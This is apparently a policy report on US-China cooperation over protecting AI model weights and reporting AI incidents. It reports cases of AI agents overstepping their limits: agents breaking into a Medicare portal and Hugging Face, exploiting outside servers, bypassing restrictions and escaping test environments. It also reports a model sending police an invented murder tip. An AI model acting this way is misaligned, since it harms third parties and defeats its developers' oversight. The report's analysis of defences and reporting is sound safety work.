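| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or opportunistic effort | Encrypted weights on servers only, logs of sensitive actions, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, well-funded terrorists, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Few people with access, software that lets staff use the weights without copying them, monitoring of insiders |
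| SL4 | Most ordinary operations by leading state hacking groups | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, processors that keep the weights encrypted during use |
| SL5 | The few operations to which the most capable states give top priority | A storage network with no outside connection, supervision of everyone who enters, very few trusted suppliers |

The same state can be the attacker at both SL4 and SL5. It may run more than a hundred SL4 operations a year, but it has the money, people and patience for only a handful of the attacks that SL5 is meant to withstand. RAND also asks for more independent layers of defence at higher levels: two at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5.

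Limits on outgoing data can slow theft because model weights are so large. Suppose a model's weights fill two terabytes, and one rack of chips running the model writes 10,000 tokens a second, or about 40 kilobytes of text. If the hardware caps the rack's outgoing data at that rate, only about 3.5 gigabytes can leave in a day, and copying the weights would take more than a year and a half. But a company with a thousand such racks sends out more than two terabytes of text every day, so a cap on its total output would protect much less. RAND's experts argued heatedly about these limits. Some thought them extremely useful, while others thought they would obstruct legitimate work without stopping a thief.

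The experts mostly agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some believed that SL3 protections would stop anyone, while others believed that no system could seriously hinder a state's top-priority operation. RAND wrote that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. It offered the levels as guidance for security teams rather than as a compliance standard, so negotiators would have to turn that guidance into a standard.

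The levels are defined by which attackers a company can withstand, so a company's level can fall as attackers improve, even if its protections stay the same. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, a proposal for an American national effort, Nevo, the RAND study's lead author, warned that AI models would increasingly strengthen attackers with few resources. A criminal group with a model like GPT-6.2 Astra could attempt operations that were beyond it in 2024. An agreement that copied RAND's 2024 list of protections might no longer keep out the attackers that SL3 is supposed to stop.

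### Where the companies stand

No frontier developer publishes enough for outsiders to work out its security level, so the available estimates are informal. In May 2025, Thiergart estimated that most frontier companies were between SL2 and SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4 and some much lower. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 newsletter article, put them at roughly SL3, which would leave them vulnerable to theft by a determined state. If both are right, the companies improved their security by less than one level while the models became much better at hacking.

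METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists weight security among the features shared by twelve companies' published policies, but the companies' promises differ in strength. In 2025, Anthropic said that its strongest models were well protected against most attackers, but its policy did not cover insiders with unusual access or skill, or states that specifically targeted the company. According to *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, an analysis from the same year, Anthropic planned to stop state-level theft at its next security standard, Google DeepMind's plans went no higher than SL4, and both were probably behind schedule.

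A promise to reach a security level before building a more dangerous model also depends on the company's willingness to wait. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally as they approached their own red lines. In November, Anthropic did put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. Its chief executive announced the delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) and said that no incident had prompted it. The announcement implies that Anthropic did not consider its existing security good enough for the next model.

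The most detailed common rules are in the European Union's Code of Practice of July 2025, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act. Under its Safety and Security chapter, a company must name the attackers it defends against, including at least insiders and non-state outsiders. It must keep a register of every place it stores the weights, encrypt them, restrict access and test its defences, or find other ways to achieve the same results. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, but Meta refused. The signatories the Commission announced that August included no major Chinese developer.

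There is less public evidence about Chinese companies. DeepSeek and several others signed an industry pledge in December 2024 that mentions infrastructure security in general terms. The Future of Life Institute found that DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai had published no full safety framework of their own by June 2026. It gave one of them an F and the other two a D- for their frameworks, compared with a B- for Anthropic. These grades cover whole frameworks, not only security, and a company that publishes little may still guard its weights well.

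Independent reviewers mostly work from documents. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored companies against 65 criteria drawn partly from nuclear power, aviation and finance, and gave quotations and reasons for each of its 780 scores so that readers can check them. But such a review assesses what companies promise, and cannot establish whether an employee could steal a copy of a model.

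### An engineer and a supplier

OpenAI found a recording device in one of its San Francisco offices around 30 September 2026, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested for allegedly hiding recording device in executive meeting room* (2026). The authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer on 9 October. Officials believe the engineer wanted to capture sensitive conversations about the company's technology, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). The engineer pleaded not guilty, Ifeng reported in November. OpenAI said it had seen no sign that anyone had accessed its model weights.

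RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) deals with the methods and know-how that make models better, which are scattered through code, documents and people's heads. Someone can pass on part of this knowledge in a short conversation. RAND proposes a separate five-level scale for securing it. In 2024, a US grand jury indicted a Google engineer on charges of stealing trade secrets about AI while secretly working for two companies in China, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*. If the charge is true, he took material that an agreement limited to weights would not have covered. Thiergart describes it as more than 500 documents about chip design.

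Intruders can get in through a supplier even when every employee is honest. In October 2026, the security startup Cathedral said that its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under twelve hours and reached salary records and internal messages. eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (October 2026) reported that Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion, which exposed some customers' contact and account details but no model weights, source code or conversations with its models. Anthropic said that Cathedral had exaggerated the danger and broken the rules of its programme for reporting flaws, while Cathedral said it had followed normal research standards.

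An earlier case at Anthropic also involved a supplier. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. This was serious because Anthropic had withheld the model from the public, but the company could still end the group's access. If the group had copied the weights, Anthropic could not have stopped it from using the model.

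None of these cases involved a reported loss of weights. Offices and business software are easier targets than the servers that hold the weights, so the cases are weak evidence of how well the companies protect those servers. They do show that threats from employees and suppliers, which a company at SL3 should be able to withstand, are a practical problem for both leading American developers.

### When the other party is the thief

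Most of the attackers that SL4 and SL5 are meant to stop are governments. RAND's study cites an FBI director's suggestion that China had more than 175,000 hackers, and a press report that American spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011. Neither figure concerns AI, but both countries could make a serious attempt to steal a rival's weights, and each would expect the other to try.

Neither government will describe its companies' actual defences, because a list of alarms, suppliers or staff checks would help the other side plan its next operation. A ban on spying would also be unworkable. Spies hide their work, so neither government could tell whether the other was complying, and each would expect to lose valuable intelligence by complying itself.

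They could still agree on a common minimum standard for keeping out criminals, terrorists and dishonest employees, roughly the attackers that SL3 is meant to stop. The standard should describe results and leave the methods to each company. For example, a rival would learn almost nothing about a company's methods from the requirement that "no employee can copy the weights alone". Guest and Williams list topics that experts from both countries could discuss without giving away sensitive capabilities, including joint efforts against the spread of AI to third parties and norms on what researchers publish.

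The two governments could also exchange information about criminals. If American police learned that a gang was offering data-centre staff money for copies of models, they could warn Beijing without naming any American company. Information about software flaws would be harder to share, because intelligence agencies use unrepaired flaws themselves. The governments would probably disclose only flaws that a supplier was already repairing.

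The most useful message would be a warning that someone has stolen weights. It could give the model's name, its most dangerous abilities, the likely date of the theft and whether anyone was offering copies for sale. Defenders could then prepare as they would for an open-weight release. The warning could also include a hash of the weights so that companies renting out computers could recognise the stolen files, though only exact copies, since changing a single weight changes the hash.

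Companies will hesitate to admit that their model weights have been stolen, even to their own governments, so warnings between governments depend on domestic reporting rules. A government will also hesitate to warn another if it suspects that the other's agents are the thieves, because the warning would reveal that it had detected the theft. It often takes months to work out who was behind an intrusion, so the parties could agree to warn each other before they know, and to treat a warning as neither an accusation nor an admission. In a crisis, the same warning would go through the emergency channel.

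### Who benefits from a rival's security

Suppose a Chinese developer has trained an unusually good hacking model and has not released it. American hospitals are safer if the developer guards it well, because the US government could not recall a copy that a criminal had stolen. Chinese banks likewise benefit from good security at OpenAI. Better security would also reduce false accusations, because when weights are stolen from a poorly guarded company, its government may blame the rival government for a theft that an employee committed.

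Security also makes it easier for developers to be cautious. Amodei wrote that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. That lead gives a company time to test its next model, but a theft could erase the lead in a day. A developer that trusts its security can delay a release without fearing that a thief will use the model first.

These shared benefits mostly end at about SL3. American intelligence agencies gain nothing when a Chinese company learns to keep them out, and the reverse is also true. But limiting who can get near the weights hinders spies as well as criminals, so both governments would lose some access under any common standard. They might accept that loss for SL3 and still hope that the other side's companies never get much beyond it.

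One objection to better security is that it would leave each government knowing less about the other's unreleased models. Each probably relies on espionage for part of what it knows about them. Without that information, a government may overestimate its rival's progress and tell its own companies to hurry. Regular notices and counts of internal models would replace some of the lost information, but a government is likely to trust a stolen document more than a rival's declaration.

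Thiergart's fear of sabotage is still a reason to want strong security. She argued that once AI does much of AI research, a country that falls a few weeks behind might never catch up, so close rivals would have strong incentives to damage each other's models. On this view, security would matter even if China caught up and had nothing left to steal. A government confident that nobody could secretly corrupt its models would also have less reason to strike first. But these attacks would come from states, so defending against them would require SL4 or SL5, the levels about which rivals have the least to discuss.

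RAND notes that once a developer has published a model's weights, there is no value in securing any particular copy. On the same logic, the EU Code exempts a model from its security rules if anyone can download a more capable one. Once Moonshot had released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, it had nothing left to protect except versions it had held back, such as any that still contained the hacking material it had removed.

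The time lag between closed models and comparable open ones roughly measures what a criminal gains from theft. If AISI's estimate of four to seven months for cyber skills holds, a criminal who steals a closed model gets its abilities about half a year before a similar model becomes free to download. Securing the weights then gives defenders about half a year to repair their systems, which is useful but does not permanently keep those abilities from criminals.

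A common standard would also burden American companies more, because they keep more of their models closed. Many of them would welcome it if it bound their competitors too. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* argues that a safety-minded company should not adopt SL5 alone, partly because less careful rivals would overtake it. Chinese officials may worry instead that the standard is a first step towards ending open-weight release. They would accept it more easily if it applied only to models that developers had themselves chosen to keep closed.

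### Nuclear material, nuclear locks and trade secrets

The Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, which entered into force in 1987, binds its members to protect nuclear material from theft by third parties. Its protection rules originally covered only civilian material in international transport, but an amendment that took effect in 2016 extended them to civilian material and facilities within each country. Members must make theft a crime, help each other recover stolen material, and tell affected states about a theft as soon as possible. They do not have to reveal anything that would weaken their own security. The United States and China are both members, and the convention does not cover material in their weapons programmes.

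The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) supplies the detail in non-binding guidance. The guidance divides nuclear material into categories, and two kilograms of plutonium is enough to fall in the strictest. Each government then describes the attackers its facilities must withstand. Nuclear officials call this description the design basis threat and usually keep it secret. RAND's levels could provide a similar public standard for AI, based on a model's dangerous capabilities instead of the quantity of material. However, a past theft of weights would be harder to discover. An inventory can reveal that plutonium is missing, but a thief who copies weights leaves the originals in place, so a company that misses the copying may never learn of it.

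The United States gave the Soviet Union the basic designs of its nuclear locks but refused to give Pakistan the locks. *The New York Times* reported in 2007 that, after the attacks of September 2001, the United States spent almost $100 million helping Pakistan guard its nuclear weapons, with equipment such as helicopters, night-vision goggles and radiation detectors. Pakistani officials feared that the Americans wanted to learn where the weapons were or how to disable them, and would not let the Americans see how all of the equipment was used. A Chinese AI company would be just as suspicious of American security software. Shared designs and standards are more acceptable than shared products, because the recipient can build its own version and look for hidden weaknesses.

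The United States and China tried to restrain theft directly in September 2015, when Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced an undertaking on trade secrets. The following June, the American security company FireEye reported that suspected Chinese intrusions had fallen sharply, but that the decline had begun in 2014, before the undertaking. It linked the decline partly to a reorganisation of the Chinese military and to American criminal charges against Chinese officers. In November 2018, a senior official of the US National Security Agency said China was well outside the bounds of the agreement. A month later, the United States charged two men with hacking dozens of companies in association with China's Ministry of State Security. China denied the accusation.

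The 2015 wording would be even weaker for model weights. It prohibited theft for commercial advantage but did not cover ordinary espionage. The same weights can be used to write advertisements, plan military operations and find flaws in foreign networks, so a government that stole them could always claim a national security purpose. A ban on weight theft would need to cover every purpose, and that would amount to the ban on spying that neither side would accept.

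### Checking locks without seeing them

Independent auditors could examine a company's defences and tell outsiders only whether they met the standard. RUSI (2026), a British defence think tank, includes a developer's security in its definition of third-party evaluation, and companies have begun to give outsiders more access. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Anthropic has embedded staff from METR, SecureBio and Accenture with "employee-like access" to its models. Their work may not include weight security, and every outsider with such access is another possible insider threat. Auditors should be able to inspect and test the defences without ever having access to the weights.

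For a common US-China standard, each government could license auditors for its own companies. An audit team would place a decoy file, the same size as the real weights, behind the same protections and try to remove it. If all 40 independent attempts failed, the company could say with 95% confidence that comparable attackers would succeed less than about 7% of the time. The other government would receive a certificate with a code name for the company, the version of the standard, the date and the result, but it would not see the team's methods or the defenses that stopped it. The full report could stay in a safe in the company's own country, with a cryptographic commitment to prove later that nobody had rewritten it.

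A government could license incompetent auditors or issue false certificates. The two countries could test auditors' competence with an exercise like the one the OPCW uses for its laboratories. A neutral organiser would build a mock data centre with hidden weaknesses and invite audit teams from both countries to find them. Honesty is harder to test, but outsiders could review a site that holds only old models to see whether auditors applied the standard properly, without going near a frontier model. The IAEA does something similar for nuclear security, sending experts to review a country's arrangements when its government invites them and reporting to that government in confidence. The United States hosted such a visit in 2013 and China in 2017.

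If a certificate turned out to be false, the other side would face a greater risk from criminal theft than it had believed, but it would not have weakened its own defences in return. Such an audit would not reveal whether a developer's own government had copied the weights. RAND warns that companies will find it much harder to protect their weights in countries whose intelligence services target domestic organisations. A common standard could cover theft by outsiders and employees, but it would have to exclude each government's access to models built on its own territory.

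## Reporting incidents and near misses

Tests and audits look for weaknesses before anyone is hurt, but they will miss some. If countries report incidents to each other, one can learn from another's failure instead of repeating it. The channel that Trump and Xi agreed on in September 2026 is meant for AI incidents. As of mid-November, neither government had publicly said what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

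### Incidents, near misses and hazards

An incident is an event in which an AI system caused serious harm or a serious breach of security or control. A near miss is an event that could have become an incident but did not. A hazard is a condition that could lead to harm, such as a flaw that testers have found but nobody has yet triggered.

A hazard, a near miss and an incident can all come from the same fault in an AI agent. For example, an agent that schedules maintenance for a city's water pumps might be able to override the pressure limits. If testers discover this, they have found a hazard. If the agent overrides a limit one night and an engineer notices in time, that is a near miss. If the pipes burst and a hospital loses its water, that is an incident.

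In 2024 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, defined an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system harms people's health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. It defined an AI hazard as an event that could plausibly lead to an incident, which includes near misses. Rival governments would do better to treat near misses separately from other hazards, because a near miss has a date and often a victim who should be told, while other hazards may be secret weaknesses that the recipient of the report could exploit.

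The definition also determines how many reports arrive. OpenAI found one of its 2026 incidents by going back over "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). If one run in a million contained something odd and each had to be reported, a billion runs would produce a thousand reports, more than officials in Beijing or Washington would read. A rule that required reports only after death or injury would produce too few, and reporting would depend on luck, such as whether the engineer at the water company was awake.

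### From a company's logs to another country

Suppose an agent built by Northlight, the fictional company behind Halcyon 4, breaks into the server of a hospital supplier in Guangzhou while looking up prices. The next morning, a monitoring program flags the run. Northlight's security team stops the agent and saves the full record of the run, including the task, the model's reasoning, its commands and every file it touched. Only that team needs to see the record, but nobody should delete anything from it, because investigators cannot yet tell what will matter.

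Northlight then reports to the responsible US authority. It can leave out the weights, details of training and the data of customers who were not involved. It has to include the supplier's name, the times and the flaw that the agent used, or officials can't judge the danger or warn anyone. Some facts in an early report will turn out to be wrong, so the form should let the company mark information as provisional.

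The American authority sends the Chinese authority a warning to pass on to the supplier. The supplier needs to know which server the agent entered and when, which files it read or changed, how to fix the security flaw and whom to call. It does not need Northlight's prompts and tools, or an account of what else the model can do. If the flaw is in a widely used product, the authority should tell the manufacturer before describing it to anyone else, and give the supplier a temporary fix.

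Other participating countries need only the lesson from an incident. For example, they might learn that an agent with a harmless research task attacked a server after its ordinary requests failed, that the developer noticed nine hours later, and that a limit on the agent's network access would have stopped the attack. That version would not name the company, the victim or either country, and the authority could publish it once the vulnerability was fixed. Each version should mark what the sender has removed, so that readers don't mistake an omission about stolen personal data for evidence that the agent took none.

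In February 2025, the OECD published a common reporting framework that governments could use for such exchanges. Its 29 items, seven of them compulsory, cover the event, the harm, the people and businesses affected, and the AI system's data, model and task. A country can add its own items and still compare its reports with those of others. The OECD designed the framework for every sort of AI harm, from biased hiring to injuries caused by robots, so governments concerned with frontier models would probably want to add items on which safeguards failed and whether the model was acting on its own. The framework does not oblige anyone to file a report. China could use the same items without joining the OECD.

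### Learning and liability

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia on its approach to Washington's Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

In 1975, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a scheme for reporting near misses. Pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so the space agency NASA, which had no power over them, took over the job in 1976. NASA's staff remove names and other identifying details before they share a report. If a pilot files within ten days, the FAA will usually waive the penalty for an unintentional violation. The protection does not cover accidents or crimes. Pilots, controllers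 and others have since sent in more than two million reports.

AI companies have the same reason to stay silent as those pilots. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) recounts that when OpenAI agents hacked the software-sharing platform Hugging Face, OpenAI reported the incident to the European Commission's AI Office. The AI Office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation, although it is unclear whether the law required OpenAI to report at all. The AI Office may have been right, but another company's lawyers could conclude that it is safer to report nothing unless the law clearly requires it.

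Protecting reports can make it harder for victims to claim compensation, because they may need the reports as evidence. A reasonable compromise is to protect the report but not the underlying facts. A prosecutor or a victim could not use the company's own account against it, but could still use server logs, witnesses and anything else they found independently. A company that hid an incident would lose the protection. China's rules already offer a related protection, allowing officials to reduce or waive penalties for an operator that took reasonable precautions and reported properly.

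Between governments, the equivalent of liability is blame for an attack. An American report that a US company's agent had entered a Chinese network would be of little use if Beijing treated it as a confession to espionage. The agreement should therefore state that a report, like a warning of stolen weights, is not an admission of responsibility.

### The rules in December 2026

No US federal law clearly requires companies to report that an AI agent has broken out of its test environment, as Fischer and Presta point out. The country's compulsory reporting rules come from the states. In September, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord that commits them to four layers of controls and audits.

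| Rule | Event | Deadline | Recipient | In force? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Serious incident involving one of the most powerful general-purpose models | Without undue delay | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Yes, since August 2025 |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Yes, for companies that signed |
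| | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights | 5 days | The same | |
| | Death | 10 days | The same | |
| | Serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days | The same | |
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days | State Office of Emergency Services | Yes, since January 2026 |
| | Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | Police or another public safety authority | |
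| New York's RAISE Act | Almost the same as in California | 72 hours | State Department of Financial Services | No, from January 2027 |
| China's cybersecurity incident rules | Incident above a set level of damage, on critical infrastructure | 1 hour | The sector's regulator and the police | Yes, since November 2025 |
| | The same, for most other network operators | 4 hours | Provincial internet regulator | |

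Illinois has passed a law, SB 315, with the same 72-hour deadline and starting date as New York's. All these deadlines run from when somebody learns of the event.

California's definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. It covers death or injury caused by stolen weights or by loss of control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to escape controls, if this materially increases the risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke such deception. A thief could therefore copy a model's weights without triggering a report to California, as long as nobody was hurt. According to Fischer and Presta, none of the breakouts so far has clearly met the definition.

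The European Act's definition also leaves out some hacks, because it covers only incidents that lead to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but its guidance does not bind companies. The Code of Practice sets a deadline for reporting such breaches, which is one reason it matters that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it.

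China's rules have by far the shortest deadlines, but they cover damage to networks in China, measured by factors such as financial loss, outage length and the number of people whose data leaked. A Chinese hospital that lost its systems to an AI agent might have to report within hours, but the rules would place no clear duty to report on a Chinese developer whose agent damaged a hospital in Ohio.

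None of the rules requires the authority that receives a report to tell an affected country outside its jurisdiction. California's law lets the emergency office share reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but does not mention foreign governments. An agreement between the United States and China would have to add that requirement.

### A voluntary pilot and a 72-hour duty

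Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed an international pilot for AI incident reporting at a leaders' video meeting on 28 October 2026. He argued that most knowledge about the safety of frontier models comes from the companies that build them, while the governments and businesses that use the models encounter failures of their own. His proposal includes near misses that reveal significant risks "even if no actual harm has occurred", as quoted in AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026). Many such cases fall outside existing reporting rules.

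Countries that wished to join would first agree on common incident categories and what information to share, then look for secure ways to collect and exchange it. Wong wanted them to use the pilot to learn what works, identify practical difficulties and build confidence before considering anything wider. He pointed to aviation, which studies both accidents and near misses. He also wanted the participants to build on existing efforts instead of duplicating them.

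Participation in the pilot would be voluntary, and countries could withhold information for legitimate security or commercial reasons, according to EconoTimes' *Wong Proposes Voluntary Pilot to Share Cross-Border AI Incident Reports* (2026). Finland and Norway, which hosted the meeting, said interested countries would continue at expert level. They set no timetable and did not say that anyone had accepted the pilot.

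The best feature of Wong's proposal is that it would bring in reports from users, such as hospitals and police forces, who do not need the developer's permission to describe what a model did to them. But the exemption for security and commercial reasons is broad enough to cover almost any embarrassing event. Users also often cannot tell why a model failed, so the most useful reports would combine their accounts with the developer's logs, which the pilot could not compel a developer to provide.

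The Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank in Mumbai, had asked for something stricter. Its report *The Essential Convergence*, launched in Geneva on 6 July, recommends mandatory reporting of serious AI safety incidents within about 72 hours, according to Free Press Journal's *Strategic Foresight Group Unveils AI Report* (2026). It also suggests training compute of around 10^26 to 10^27 operations as an international reference point for extra safety measures. That range would be a poor way to decide who must report incidents, because Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3 both fall below it, and even a small model with internet access can do harm.

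Seventy-two hours is a sensible deadline for a first report. It matches the new laws in New York and Illinois, and gives a company time to check that the event was real. It is too slow for an ongoing attack, which would need an urgent warning through a crisis channel. A compulsory system also needs an exact definition of a serious incident, though a voluntary pilot can start without one.

The two proposals would work well together, with compulsory reporting for a short list of serious incidents and voluntary reporting for near misses. Opinions differ on how ready governments are for either. ICT4Peace's *New Report Finds Emerging AI Safety Convergence* (2026), a note on the Strategic Foresight Group's report, describes the United States, China and other powers as adopting increasingly complementary approaches to the most severe risks. *Informal Diplomacy for Global AI Safety* (2026), a report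 from the Graduate Institute in Geneva, ranks incident reporting among the most feasible forms of cooperation, because states can take part without sharing sensitive details. But Siddiqui and colleagues found only weak overlap between American and Chinese documents on disclosing information to outsiders.

### The false tip in Philadelphia

At about 11:30 p.m. on 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police an invented tip about a real unsolved murder. Anthropic had told it to make up and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. The instructions ruled out logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but not filling in forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic* (2026). The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description.

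The police system marked the tip as spam, and nobody investigated it. Anthropic found it in its own test logs on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), and disclosed it on 9 October. In The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026), the police criticised the company for taking two months to report it. Anthropic took 72 days to find the tip and another 11 to disclose it, so a reporting deadline that started at discovery could have shortened the delay by at most 11 days.

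The tip was a near miss. It could have directed a murder investigation at the wrong person if a spam filter had not happened to stop the email before it reached a detective. None of the rules in the table would have required a report, because nobody was hurt and no computer system was breached. Wong's pilot would have covered it, and the police could have reported it if they had noticed it. No other country would have been told under any existing arrangement, although the lesson would have been useful abroad, since any developer that lets agents practise on live websites could make the same mistake.

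Anthropic's October report also described Claude models exploiting flaws in outside servers and bypassing restrictions to get data that was for sale. These are closer to security breaches, and the worst of them might count as serious under the European Code. Anthropic responded by cutting off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behaviour. Other developers would benefit more from knowing about that precaution than the name of a website.

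### The Medicare statistics service

An OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, early on 19 June 2026, Australian time. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending and was running it internally, without its public models' usual safeguards. After failing to get non-public data from another Australian agency, the agent turned to the portal and retrieved public and non-public information. OpenAI and the Australian government say there is no evidence that the agent reached personal records, according to Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026).

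OpenAI's security team had documented the break-in by 12 August. On 10 September the company emailed a public tip-off address run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. Staff opened the email almost 36 hours later and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. Information Age, working from documents tabled in the Australian parliament, found that the news reached the prime minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute nine days after the email.

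The accounts differed on whether the agent had written files to an internal server. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said it had, but OpenAI's published account did not confirm this. OpenAI's email to Services Australia, which ABC News later obtained, said that the agent had created and read back "a small test file". A common reporting form with a field for anything the system changed would have given everyone this information at the same time.

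This was an incident by the definition used here because the agent breached the security of a government system, even though it did little damage. California's law did not require a report, since nobody was hurt, and the laws in New York and Illinois would not have either. Under the European Code, the break-in might have counted as a serious cybersecurity breach. OpenAI would then have had to report it by about 17 August, but to the EU rather than to Australia. The European rules also largely exclude models that a company uses only internally. If OpenAI had been required to tell the affected country within 72 hours, Australia would have known by 15 August, almost four weeks earlier than it did.

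The Australian government learned of the incident only because OpenAI chose to report it. The US-China channel would not have helped, because Australia is not part of it. OpenAI later apologised and acknowledged that it should have shared preliminary findings before finishing its investigation. The inbox was also part of the problem, so each country needs an address for foreign AI incidents that staff check at weekends.

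### Weaknesses in cryptography

While testing unreleased models in the months before December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic independently discovered weaknesses in some of the cryptographic methods that secure the internet. The companies explained in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. They do not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies told the US government promptly, and neither is publishing its methods.

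On 2 December, American security agencies announced that AI companies had made discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems in use, but described no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The National Security Agency urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to post-quantum encryption.

The models did what the researchers asked, nobody broke into anything, and no control failed. The discovery is a hazard, and none of the rules for AI incidents required the companies to report it. The US government would probably have heard of it anyway. Constantin (2026) writes in *Labs told NSA they could plausibly break encryption with more compute* that Axios described the NSA's oversight of unreleased models as "a secret regulatory regime" and reported that the administration had rejected or pulled back several of the models.

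Other countries received the warning when the public did. The companies' statement mentions private reports only to the US government. Washington would have had a reason to keep the details from Beijing, because an intelligence agency that can break a rival's encryption can read its secrets. A Chinese company in the same position would also face a legal obstacle. A 2021 Chinese regulation requires makers of network products to report security flaws to the industry ministry within two days, and bars anyone from giving unpublished details to foreign organisations other than the product's maker.

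An agreement on incidents should therefore leave out discoveries like this one, or promise only a public warning with advice on what to do. A bank in Shanghai can replace its encryption without knowing how the old method might fail. Even a public warning needs care. On 30 November, two days before the NSA told operators to hurry, Anthropic announced a theoretical attack on encryption standards built for the quantum era. Independent cryptographers considered the attack impractical. The two announcements seemed to conflict, and Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) report in *The world is not ending* that even cybersecurity experts struggled to judge how serious the threat was. The prices of Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies fell sharply.

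### What aviation, nuclear power and public health do

International aviation rules make the country where an aircraft crashes responsible for the investigation. It must promptly notify the countries where the aircraft was registered, operated, designed and built, and each may send a representative. The investigators' only purpose is to prevent another accident, and any inquiry into blame is separate. They should send preliminary findings within 30 days and publish a final report within a year if they can.

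For AI, the victim's country would take the role of the country where the plane crashed, and the developer's government would send the representative. The United States and China have worked together this way in aviation. After a China Eastern Airlines Boeing 737 crashed in March 2022 with 132 people on board, American investigators went to China, and technicians in Washington helped recover data from the plane's flight recorders. But three years later, China had not published a full report on the cause.

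Aviation's near-miss reporting has failed for a different reason, which is that the regulator did not act on the information it had. In January 2025, an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. American investigators later found in the FAA's existing data 85 occasions in just over three years when an airliner and a helicopter had come dangerously close there. An AI reporting system therefore needs somebody whose job is to look for patterns and demand changes.

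The international rule on reporting nuclear accidents followed the Chernobyl accident of 26 April 1986. The Soviet government said nothing in public until the evening of 28 April, after workers at a Swedish power station had detected the radiation. A convention on early notification came into force six months later. If an accident releases, or is likely to release, radioactive material that could affect the safety of another state, the government must notify the affected states and the International Atomic Energy Agency "forthwith". It must give the time, place and nature of the accident, and later its likely cause and development. The United States and China have both joined the convention.

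The convention covers only accidents with effects across borders, and a government decides for itself whether its accident qualifies. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected a faint cloud of radioactive ruthenium. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals, and most likely to the Mayak reprocessing plant, but Russia denied that there had been an accident there. The amounts reaching Europe were harmless, so Russia may not have broken the convention even if the scientists were right.

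The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES) rates events from 0 to 7 to tell the public how serious they are. Raters consider the effect on people and the environment, the damage to barriers inside the plant, and how many layers of protection were left. Counting the remaining layers lets them rate near misses. In 2002, inspectors at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through most of the reactor's steel lid, leaving about a centimetre of lining. Nobody was hurt, but the event was rated level 3.

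The same method would make the rating of AI incidents depend much less on luck. The false murder tip got past the model's instructions and Anthropic's monitoring, and was stopped only by a spam filter that nobody had installed for that purpose. A rater who counted layers of protection would judge it more serious than its consequences suggest. Ratings can change, however, so governments should not let an early one delay a warning. Japan rated the Fukushima accident of March 2011 level 4 on its second day, and did not raise it to level 7 until a month later.

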